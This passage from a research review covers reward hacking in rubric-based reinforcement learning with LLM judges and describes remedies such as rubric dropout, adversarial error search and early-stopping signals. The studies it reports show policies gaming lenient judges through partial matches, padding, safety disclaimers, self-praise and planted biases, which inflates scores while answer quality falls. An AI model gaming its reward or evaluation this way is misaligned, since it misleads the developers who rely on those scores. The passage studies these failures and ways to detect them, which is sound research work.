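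If the judge newly credits three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one weighted 5, the rate is 50%.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
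| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

At the end of the medical run with the weak judge, that judge's reward was still rising, but the reward based on the panel's verdicts had gone from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. At that point, according to the panel, about two-thirds of what the policy had apparently just learned was missing from its answers. With the strong judge, the judge's reward and the panel-based reward rose together.

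The rise in the rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. The policy writes a new answer at every check, so some criteria become newly credited by chance, and a lenient judge would wrongly credit many of them even if the policy had learned nothing. That may be why the rate in science was already 63% at the first check. The true rates could be higher, though, because requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion leaves out cases where only two did.

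Results on HealthBench, which the team graded with another model, GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. The policy trained against the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. When the team repeated the medical run against the weak judge with larger policies, of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

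An ordinary accuracy test would not have suggested such different outcomes. The team compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, hardly better than the strong judge. The answers in this test came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of the judges. A difference of four to six points on such answers seems to have mattered much more once a policy was optimising against the judge.

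### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into groups. Suppose a criterion for the insurance memo is "states that the contract covers only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents". The three main kinds of error would look like this:

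- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The memo says that the accident must be external but omits the other two conditions. The judge accepts one part as if it were the whole.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The memo argues that choking should count as an accident. The judge infers that the writer must have had the conditions in mind, although the memo never states them.
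- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The memo discusses what accident insurance usually covers. The judge accepts this because it is on the right topic, or because it mentions a related but different condition.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. As the policies improved, they produced more answers that triggered the same kinds of error and did not seem to trigger new ones.

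Each judge graded all the criteria for an answer in one call, and Liao and colleagues found that judges are more lenient when they grade this way. This probably explains little of the difference here, because having the models grade each medical criterion separately changed their agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

Splitting the insurance criterion into three would leave less room for partial credit, and would follow Li and colleagues' rule that each criterion should check only one thing. The next section covers remedies, including a signal that Mahmoud and colleagues propose for when to stop training.

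### When the criteria leave something out

In the medical run with the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together, so by that measure training had worked. Mahmoud and colleagues then gave the panel 500 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the starting policy and one from the final policy, and had it assess the pairs with and without the rubrics.

When given the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the starting policy's answer on 78.4%. The policy had become better at meeting the criteria while its answers, in the panel's view, became worse. Because the same models gave both verdicts, a more accurate judge would not have solved this problem.

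The ratings without a rubric show what changed. They run from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and average the three models' scores.

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly reward including things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for something the answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or bore its reader.

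The policy improved on the inclusion criteria, which carried most of the weight. The share it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add these to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims, but not necessarily a higher proportion of false claims. When the team compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the error rate. The factual correctness scale counted errors (one or two for a 5, three or four for a 3), so an answer could get a lower rating just by making more claims. The number of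 errors may still matter more than the rate for a patient who acts on one false claim.

The second verdict was also somewhat less free of criteria than the comparison makes it seem. The judges had no list of facts to check, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. Some doctors might prefer the more complete answers, but no people took part in this comparison.

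Training against a strong judge reduced quality less than training against a weak one. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

The two kinds of verdict conflicted less often on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for avoiding faults. The rubric favoured the trained policy while judges without the rubric favoured the starting policy in 33.0% of clear cases, compared with 70.4% on the team's own prompts. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because the same policy wrote both sets of answers. A proper test would be to train one policy on the original rubrics and another on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding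 faults.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the explanation is correlational. They also ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance. Both parts of the study used a panel of language models as the reference, and the panel may share errors with the judges it was used to check.

### Which biases a policy finds

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in a judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades an answer by the rubric and another only looks for a particular feature. The policy's reward is:

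reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

The team compared biases toward four features: particular wording, a kind or reassuring tone, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. On medical questions, for example, the wording bias added a bonus for closing phrases such as "feel free". They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Because they knew the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could date the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had become a noticeable part of the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

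The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs, at very different times. The team suspected that this depended on how often the feature already appeared in good answers, which they measured with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature ÷ odds that a poor answer has it

If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones end with "feel free to ask", the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25.

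| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | not during the run |
| HealthBench | Format | – | not during the run |

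Within each set of tasks, the policy found features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric reinforces such features along with the good answers they appear in, so the policy uses them and earns the bonus more often. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training on the rubric initially worked against it. There were only six runs, and the order isn't perfect when the two sets of tasks are combined, but the idea is plausible. It implies that the most natural-looking biases, such as a preference for thorough answers, would be among the first that a policy finds.

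A larger bonus sped up discovery. With the wording bias on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 for a bonus of 0.3, step 91 for 0.5 and step 70 for 1.0. How quickly the feature then spread seemed to depend more on how hard it was to produce. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced it at least 95% of the time for wording, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format also spread by far the most slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

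A more capable policy might therefore be quicker to exploit a bias when doing so requires an answer that is hard to write. Wang and colleagues tested only one small policy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, larger policies were no faster at exploiting the judge, but none of the errors in that study required a hard-to-write answer.

Short trials can miss hacking. The judges in the two runs without hacking were just as biased as the others, but Wang and colleagues think the features were so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed much longer to find them. A developer who stopped the self-praise runs at step 400 would also have seen no sign of a problem.

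The self-praise bias did the most damage, even though the policy found it later than the tone and wording biases. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only slightly with the tone bias, to 43.2, and the wording bias, to 44.4, and it fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias on a separate test of instruction following, where the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

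These planted biases are simpler than real ones. Each gives a fixed bonus for a feature that is either present or absent, while a real judge might favour confident language a little in one answer and a lot in another. The rubric judge used to represent true quality is also a language model with its own biases.

An outside benchmark doesn't always reveal the damage, either. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in general conversation, the policy that had learned on VerInstruct to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting policy and 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored some of the same habits.

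## Ways to keep a judge reliable during training

A developer who finds reward hacking can improve the judge if it misapplies the criteria, change the criteria if they leave something out, or stop training earlier if it has gone on too long.

### A more accurate judge

Before choosing their two training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the majority vote of their panel. The table shows the share of each candidate's verdicts that credited a criterion the panel had rejected.

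| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two judges the team chose, greatly reduced exploitation but cost much more to run than GPT-4o-mini. The 20-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as the 120-billion-parameter one, so a developer might get most of the benefit for less money, but the team didn't train a policy against the smaller model.

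For some criteria, a program can replace part of the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion has an exact target, such as a time or a number, a language model only copies the value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The model isn't shown the target or the image. If it had the target, it might copy that instead, and if it had the image, it might work out the value itself and credit an answer that never stated it. Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when the team rewarded only correct final answers, though the system had several other new features. In an insurance memo, a program could check the date of death this way, but not the argument about choking.

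### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cheap judge but makes its errors harder to exploit. If the judge accepts a tidy summary as proof that an answer is "well organised", a policy trained on the full rubric earns that credit at every step. At each step, Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging cost.

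On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion, and GRPO's rescaling cancels this effect. But the noise in a lead depends on how many criteria contribute to it. Suppose two answers are each five points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other by one point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first answer and 1.1 for the second. Training should then reinforce a broad improvement more reliably than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

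They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, scored the models' responses to new prompts: 1,000 difficult ones from HealthBench and 368 from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected.

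| Field | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, the best checkpoint from the run without dropout scored 31.2, more than the later average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed. It hardly changed the score on the training rubrics. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly worse result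 than dropping none.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after the other is dropped. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both copies are dropped only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across two fields and three model sizes.

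Differences this small may be due to chance. The team repeated only one set-up, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. Two runs with ordinary 50% dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2, so only one of the two showed a gain, of three points. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, but it also comes from single runs.

### Searching for answers the judge gets wrong

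Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for a reward model's errors before a policy can exploit them. Their method, REFORM, starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best:

1. A language model trained to write preferred answers writes a new version of the good answer. At each point it chooses among its five likeliest word fragments, favouring those that lower the reward model's score.
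2. A second model, trained on reversed preferences, writes a new version of the bad answer, favouring fragments that raise the score.
3. If the new good answer scores below the original bad one, or the new bad answer scores above the original good one, REFORM adds the pair to the training data with the correct label.
4. The developers train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

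On two datasets about harmful requests, this added about 10% more pairs. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs each, neither drop is clearly real. The reward model had to be retrained from scratch, because updating the existing one on the new pairs alone lowered its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

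The new reward models were more robust on average when Pathmanathan and Huang padded the test answers or repeated or misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to capitalised harmful words. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the search finds every weakness.

No person checks the new answers in REFORM, so the method assumes that they deserve their labels. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave −3.6 to a refusal and 0.7 to a suggestion of dirt or cat litter. But the refusal was rambling and full of garbled words, so it may have deserved part of its low score. The problem would be worse in law, where we can't rely on any model to write only sound memos. Lawyers would have to label the new pairs, though the search would direct their time to answers likely to expose errors.

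### Adding criteria during training

Rubrics written before training can't anticipate everything a policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant detail about solubility.

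Their method compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier one. At each step, another language model, o3-mini, examines eight such pairs for each prompt and writes new weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric. This takes much more compute than dropout, because every prompt needs eight comparisons and the judge then has to grade answers against a longer rubric.

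The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts. The table shows its win rates on two tests of conversation, judged by language models.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
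| Plus criteria from comparisons with the starting policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step's policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Adjusting for length removed the whole 16-point gain from the human-written rubric, which suggests that the policy had mainly learned to write longer answers. Criteria from comparisons still gave a two- to three-point gain after the adjustment. When the team trained on expert-written science rubrics instead, adding criteria from comparisons with the previous step's policy raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%.

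Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training update can't exceed a constant multiplied by the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that the added criteria belong to the true standard of quality, and o3-mini could add one that doesn't. DR Tulu, a research system covered in a later section, also changes its rubrics during training.

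*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a judge's most important task is to distinguish the best answers from very good ones, because training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers. If all sixteen memos in a group state the contract's conditions, a criterion that checks for those conditions has no effect on the memos' GRPO advantages. A criterion about who must prove the cause of death might still separate them. The paper reports that rubrics built to make such distinctions were highly effective in training. It also argues that rubrics transfer well to answers from other models because they ignore irrelevant features. Ignoring those features also means that rubrics do not penalise padding.

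Giving more weight to existing criteria that separate the answers is not an adequate substitute. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that does this, in medicine, and it averaged 27.0 on the reference score, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. They suspect that the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

### Penalties for errors and padding

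The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied put little weight on avoiding faults, so adding penalties is an obvious remedy. They recommend testing it but didn't do so. The evidence from other studies is mixed. Fixed general criteria helped in two of the three columns above, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, penalties lowered the HealthBench score because the grader was poor at judging negative criteria.

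Rules that a program can apply avoid that problem. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer exceeds a length limit, repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages. They also set it to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so minor merits can't compensate for a serious failure. But a model can still pad its answers up to the length limit. Late in the ordinary science run in *Rubric Dropout*, every answer reached the maximum length, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

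Substantive errors are harder to penalise. The criterion "contains no false statement of law" is easy to write, but applying it means checking every statement and citation in the memo.

### Deciding when to stop

Wang and colleagues point out that changing rubrics and adding negative criteria may reduce reward hacking, but neither detects it. A developer still needs to know when further training has stopped helping.

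A KL penalty doesn't identify the best stopping point. Mahmoud and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.01 in all their main runs, and the policy still exploited the weak judge. They didn't try other values, so a higher one might have worked better. Gao and colleagues' results suggest a stronger penalty would have acted much like stopping early.

A held-out judge gives more direct evidence. The developer uses it to score the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. The reference judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. At 20 times the price, grading 1,000 answers every 20 steps costs about as much as having the training judge grade 1,000 extra answers at every step. Once the developer has used the held-out judge's scores to select a checkpoint, they are no longer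 an independent measure of that checkpoint's quality, so the developer needs another test.

### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measure how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

self-internalisation gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it)

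If a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.50 without it, the gap is log(0.50 ÷ 0.60) = −0.18. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.57, the gap shrinks to −0.05. At a gap of zero, the policy would write as if it had the rubric even when it doesn't.

The comparison works because the answers written with the rubric are good from the start. With the medical rubrics, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 by the panel's verdicts, about twice what any trained policy of that size scored without them. The answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so a smaller gap meant that the policy's ordinary answers were becoming more like them.

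Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly, so where they peak is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score in all four runs, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With larger policies in medicine, the gap and the reference score peaked at the same step for the 14-billion-parameter model and 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter one. Across the three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak, so the benefit was small in these runs.

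The gap can't detect faults that the rubric omits. In medicine, the gap kept improving until the end of training with the strong judge, but the panel preferred the starting policy's answers when it judged without rubrics. A developer relying on the gap would have continued training.

### What stronger models can establish

Most of these tests use a stronger language model as the reference judge. Scoring two training methods with the same reference judge can show which one scores better. If that judge always scores five points too high, the error cancels out in the comparison. A constant error also can't make the reference score fall while the training judge's score rises.

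Errors that depend on the kind of answer don't cancel out. If the reference judge penalizes repeated headings more than experts do, it will exaggerate the benefit of any method that prevents them. If it overrates confident language, as the training judge does, it will miss hacking that relies on such language. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many errors, so adding more models may not help.

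Evidence that these references agree with experts is limited. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts only on answers from older models. Rezaei and colleagues collected human grades for 500 prompts in each of their two datasets, but used the grades to choose a judge before training. Neither check measures how accurate the judges are on answers from late in a training run.

### How many expert labels a check needs

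Experts could make that check by comparing answers from the starting policy and the current one. If each comparison uses a different prompt and opinion is fairly evenly split, the number needed for 95% confidence is about:

comparisons = 0.96 ÷ (margin of error)²

The costs below use the $16 per judgement from *JudgmentBench*.

| Margin of error | Comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | $1,552 |
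| ±5 points | 385 | $6,160 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | $17,088 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | $38,416 |

About 100 comparisons would be enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in the medical run, where the panel preferred the starting policy on 78.4% of prompts. A sample that small couldn't confirm an improvement of two or three points. Five checks, each accurate to ±5 points, would cost $30,800 and take 1,925 comparisons in total, about 0.04% of the number of verdicts in R1-Zero's training run.

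These figures are minimums, for two reasons:

- **Labels on the same prompt overlap.** Mahmoud and colleagues' 3,220 medical labels covered only 100 prompts. If labels on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 780 independent ones, and the margin would be ±3.5 points instead of ±1.7. New prompts are therefore more useful than more criteria per prompt.
- **Experts make mistakes.** If the current policy's answer is truly better on 70% of prompts, but each expert identifies the better answer only 80% of the time, experts will prefer the current policy on just 62%. Detecting this smaller lead takes almost three times as many comparisons.

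A held-out judge can reduce the number of expert comparisons needed. It judges a very large set of pairs, and experts judge a random sample of them to measure and correct its average error. If the judge and the experts disagree on 15% of pairs, a margin of ±5 points takes about 230 expert comparisons instead of 385. If they disagree on 29%, as the experts in *GDPval* did with one another, this simple correction may not reduce the number at all.

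The experts should compare new answers at each check without seeing the rubric. If they see it, they may overlook the faults it omits.

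## Legal reasoning

Courts have already done much of the expert grading that a judge model needs. A judgment records who won and usually gives reasons, so it provides labels for the outcome and for each issue the court decided. Developers can turn these labels into a rubric without paying a lawyer to write one for every case. Lee and colleagues did this for 24,406 Korean judgments, including the insurance case.

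Court records are less useful where the law leaves the decision to the judge. For example, a Korean criminal court may be free to choose any sentence between six months and two years. If it chooses 14 months, a memo that predicted 12 isn't clearly wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore left out criminal cases and any civil or administrative judgment containing terms such as "negligence rate" or "compensation for damages". Court records also provide no labels for arguments that nobody made, or for undecided questions about a new statute.

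### Turning judgments into rubrics

Lee and colleagues built the dataset, LEGIT, by having Gemini 2.0 Flash read each judgment, describe the facts and arrange the legal issues in a tree. The top of the tree contains the claim and the court's order. Each issue below contains a party's argument and the court's conclusion, and may split into narrower issues. In the insurance case, one branch goes from whether the company must pay to whether the accident was external, and then to the cause of death.

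The median case has seven issues. The team corrected the 300 test cases by hand but left the 24,106 training cases as the model had written them. Of the 50 training cases they inspected, 46 were fully answerable from the facts provided, three were partly answerable and one was not.

The model being tested gets the facts and the claim, and has to predict the order and explain its reasoning. A judge model then checks each issue. The score is out of 10:

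score = 5 if the order is right + (2 × issues covered + 3 × issues covered with the right conclusion) ÷ number of issues

Suppose a simplified tree for the insurance case has four issues: whether the contract covers the death, whether the accident was external, whether choking caused the death, and whether an existing condition did. The first memo in the table predicts dismissal and gets three issues right but omits choking. It scores 5 + (2 × 3 + 3 × 3) ÷ 4 = 8.75.

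| Answer | Order | Coverage | Correct issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts dismissal, omits choking, gets the other issues right | 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.75 |
| Predicts payment, covers all four issues, gets all of them wrong | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says only "the claim is dismissed" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

OpenAI's o3 made the main mistake in the second memo. It concluded from a paramedic's report that choking had caused the death. A smaller Korean model, EXAONE 3.5, failed to list the three conditions for an insured accident, so its analysis missed the central issue. The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

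The one-line answer scores more than twice as much as the second memo because half the points depend on the order. A lawyer preparing for trial might still learn more from the second memo, which identifies what the parties will argue about.

### How well lawyers and models agree

Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers, seven people in all, graded the same 44 answers on a total of 300 issues. Their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. At the reported hours and pay, grading each answer took about nine minutes and cost about $27.

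Agreement was this high partly because the lawyers had a list of the issues and the court's conclusions. Lee and colleagues also calculated alpha on total scores, and half of each total comes from the order, which is fairly easy to check.

Gemini and GPT models reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. Among the smaller open models, Gemma 3 reached 0.53 with 12 billion parameters and 0.20 with 4 billion. Lee and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the lawyers in detail and found that it often credited something the lawyers had rejected but rarely did the reverse. It tended to accept a concept that was similar to the right one but legally different, even though the prompt had told it to be very strict about such distinctions, for example between ownership and possession. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of imprecise matching in medicine and science, where policies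 exploited it.

The judge models agreed with one another more closely when they checked each issue on the list separately than when they scored the whole answer from 0 to 10, even though they were given the full judgment for the overall score.

### Why training reduced coverage

Lee and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with GRPO, using the LEGIT score as the reward. The 27-billion-parameter version graded the answers during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the test answers. Training raised the average score from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of the 27-billion-parameter model without this training. The trained model got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues.

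Another policy, rewarded only for predicting the right order, reached 4.31. It predicted fewer orders correctly than the policy trained on the full score, so rewarding the reasoning seems to have improved the predictions too. The team ran each version once and tested it on 300 cases, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues suggest that coverage fell because the policy learned to avoid subtle issues, where a wrong conclusion does more harm than saying nothing. The scoring formula gives no direct reward for this. If p is the chance that the policy's conclusion on an issue is right, then

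direct gain from covering an issue = (2 + 3p) ÷ number of issues

In a case with seven issues, covering one more issue adds 0.29 points even if the conclusion is always wrong and 0.71 if it is always right, while omitting it adds nothing.

Avoiding an issue can therefore raise the expected score only by improving the rest of the answer. Because the order is worth 5 points, discussing an issue that the policy always gets wrong would have to lower the chance of a correct order by more than about 6 percentage points (0.29 ÷ 5). For an issue it gets right half the time, the drop would have to exceed 10 percentage points. The thresholds are slightly lower if the mistake also leads to a wrong conclusion on a broader issue.

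Drops of this size are plausible, because a model that wrongly accepts choking as the cause of death will probably predict that the company has to pay. In the team's tests, answers got broader issues wrong more often when they got a narrower issue wrong than when they omitted the narrower issues. But this is a correlation, and a difficult case could cause both mistakes.

Coverage could also have fallen without the policy learning which issues were risky. A correct order earns far more reward than one extra issue, so GRPO mainly reinforces the kind of answer that tends to predict the order. If short, decisive answers predict it correctly slightly more often, the policy will write more of them and mention fewer issues. The two judges may also have applied different standards. If the training judge credited vague mentions that the test judge rejected, training gave the policy little incentive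 to be explicit. The team could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the omitted issues were the ones that the starting policy usually got wrong.

The formula has no penalty for irrelevant issues, so a policy could raise its score by listing every defence it can generate. Giving coverage more weight, the obvious remedy, would increase the reward for doing this.

Lee and colleagues improved coverage without any training by adding ten retrieved statutes and precedents to the prompt. The score rose by about 0.4 points, with gains in all three parts, even though one of the search methods found only about 4% of the sources the court had cited. The researchers did not test retrieval and reinforcement learning together.

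### Checking and correcting each step

LEGIT's judge grades a finished answer, while *LegalReasoner* checks each step as the model writes it and tries to repair the faulty ones. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 185,495 Hong Kong cases from 1900 to 2023 and kept 58,130 that had a clear claim, disputed points and a judgment. Their system, built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, lists the points in dispute, reasons about them step by step, and predicts whether the court upheld or rejected the claim.

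A second copy of Llama, the verifier, scores each step. Its training labels combine two methods from process supervision. GPT-4 compared the step with the court's reasoning and rated whether it was correct and whether it moved the argument forward. The team also sampled continuations from that step and measured what share reached the court's decision. The lowest of these three scores became the label.

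When the verifier scores a step below 0.5, the system assigns the error to one of eight types and applies a matching remedy. For example, it retrieves statutes and precedents when a legal principle has been misapplied, and runs a program to check the calculation when there is a mistake in compensation. In one case, a woman sued a railway company after slipping in a station. The system first treated the company as liable regardless of fault. After retrieving the relevant ordinance, it applied a standard of reasonable care instead and predicted that the claim would fail.

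The full system agreed with the court in 80.27% of cases, compared with 72.37% for a Llama model fine-tuned to predict judgments directly. Tests of partial versions show roughly where the gain came from:

| Version | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| Llama fine-tuned to predict the judgment | 72.37% |
| Disputed points and step-by-step reasoning, no verifier | 74.49% |
| Trained verifier chooses among ten answers, no correction | 76.82% |
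| Prompted model as verifier, with correction | 78.12% |
| Trained verifier, with correction | 80.27% |

Identifying disputes and reasoning in steps added about 2 points. Checking and correcting added another 5.8. Roughly 2 of those came from the trained verifier, which added 2.2 points when it replaced an untrained model in the full system and 2.3 when it only chose among finished answers. The remaining 3.6 points came from correction guided by an untrained verifier. This split is approximate because correction can't begin until a verifier has flagged a step.

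Much of the benefit of correction seems to come from looking up the law. When Shi and colleagues removed the remedy for misapplied principles, agreement fell to 77.15%, the largest drop from removing any of the eight remedies. OpenAI's o1 also reached 77.15% without the verifier or the correction rules, slightly more than the trained verifier achieved by selection alone.

An accuracy of 80% is also less impressive if most claims fail. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama agreed with the courts 61.59% of the time but had an F1 score of 21.05. It seems to have rejected nearly every claim, so the baseline for the full system should probably be about 60%, not 50%.

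### Facts written after the decision

The facts in these datasets may also make prediction too easy. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 add facts from the court's reasoning, including facts that supported the final judgment. GPT-4 and human reviewers then looked for descriptions that revealed the result, but a selection of facts can hint at the result without stating it. In the railway case, the facts include regular inspections, warning signs and a cleaning half an hour before the fall, as one would expect in a judgment for the railway company.

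The retrieval database could also leak results. Shi and colleagues excluded appeal judgments from the prediction task but kept them in the database, and they describe no step to remove appeals in the same dispute as the case being predicted. Such an appeal would reveal what the lower court had decided.

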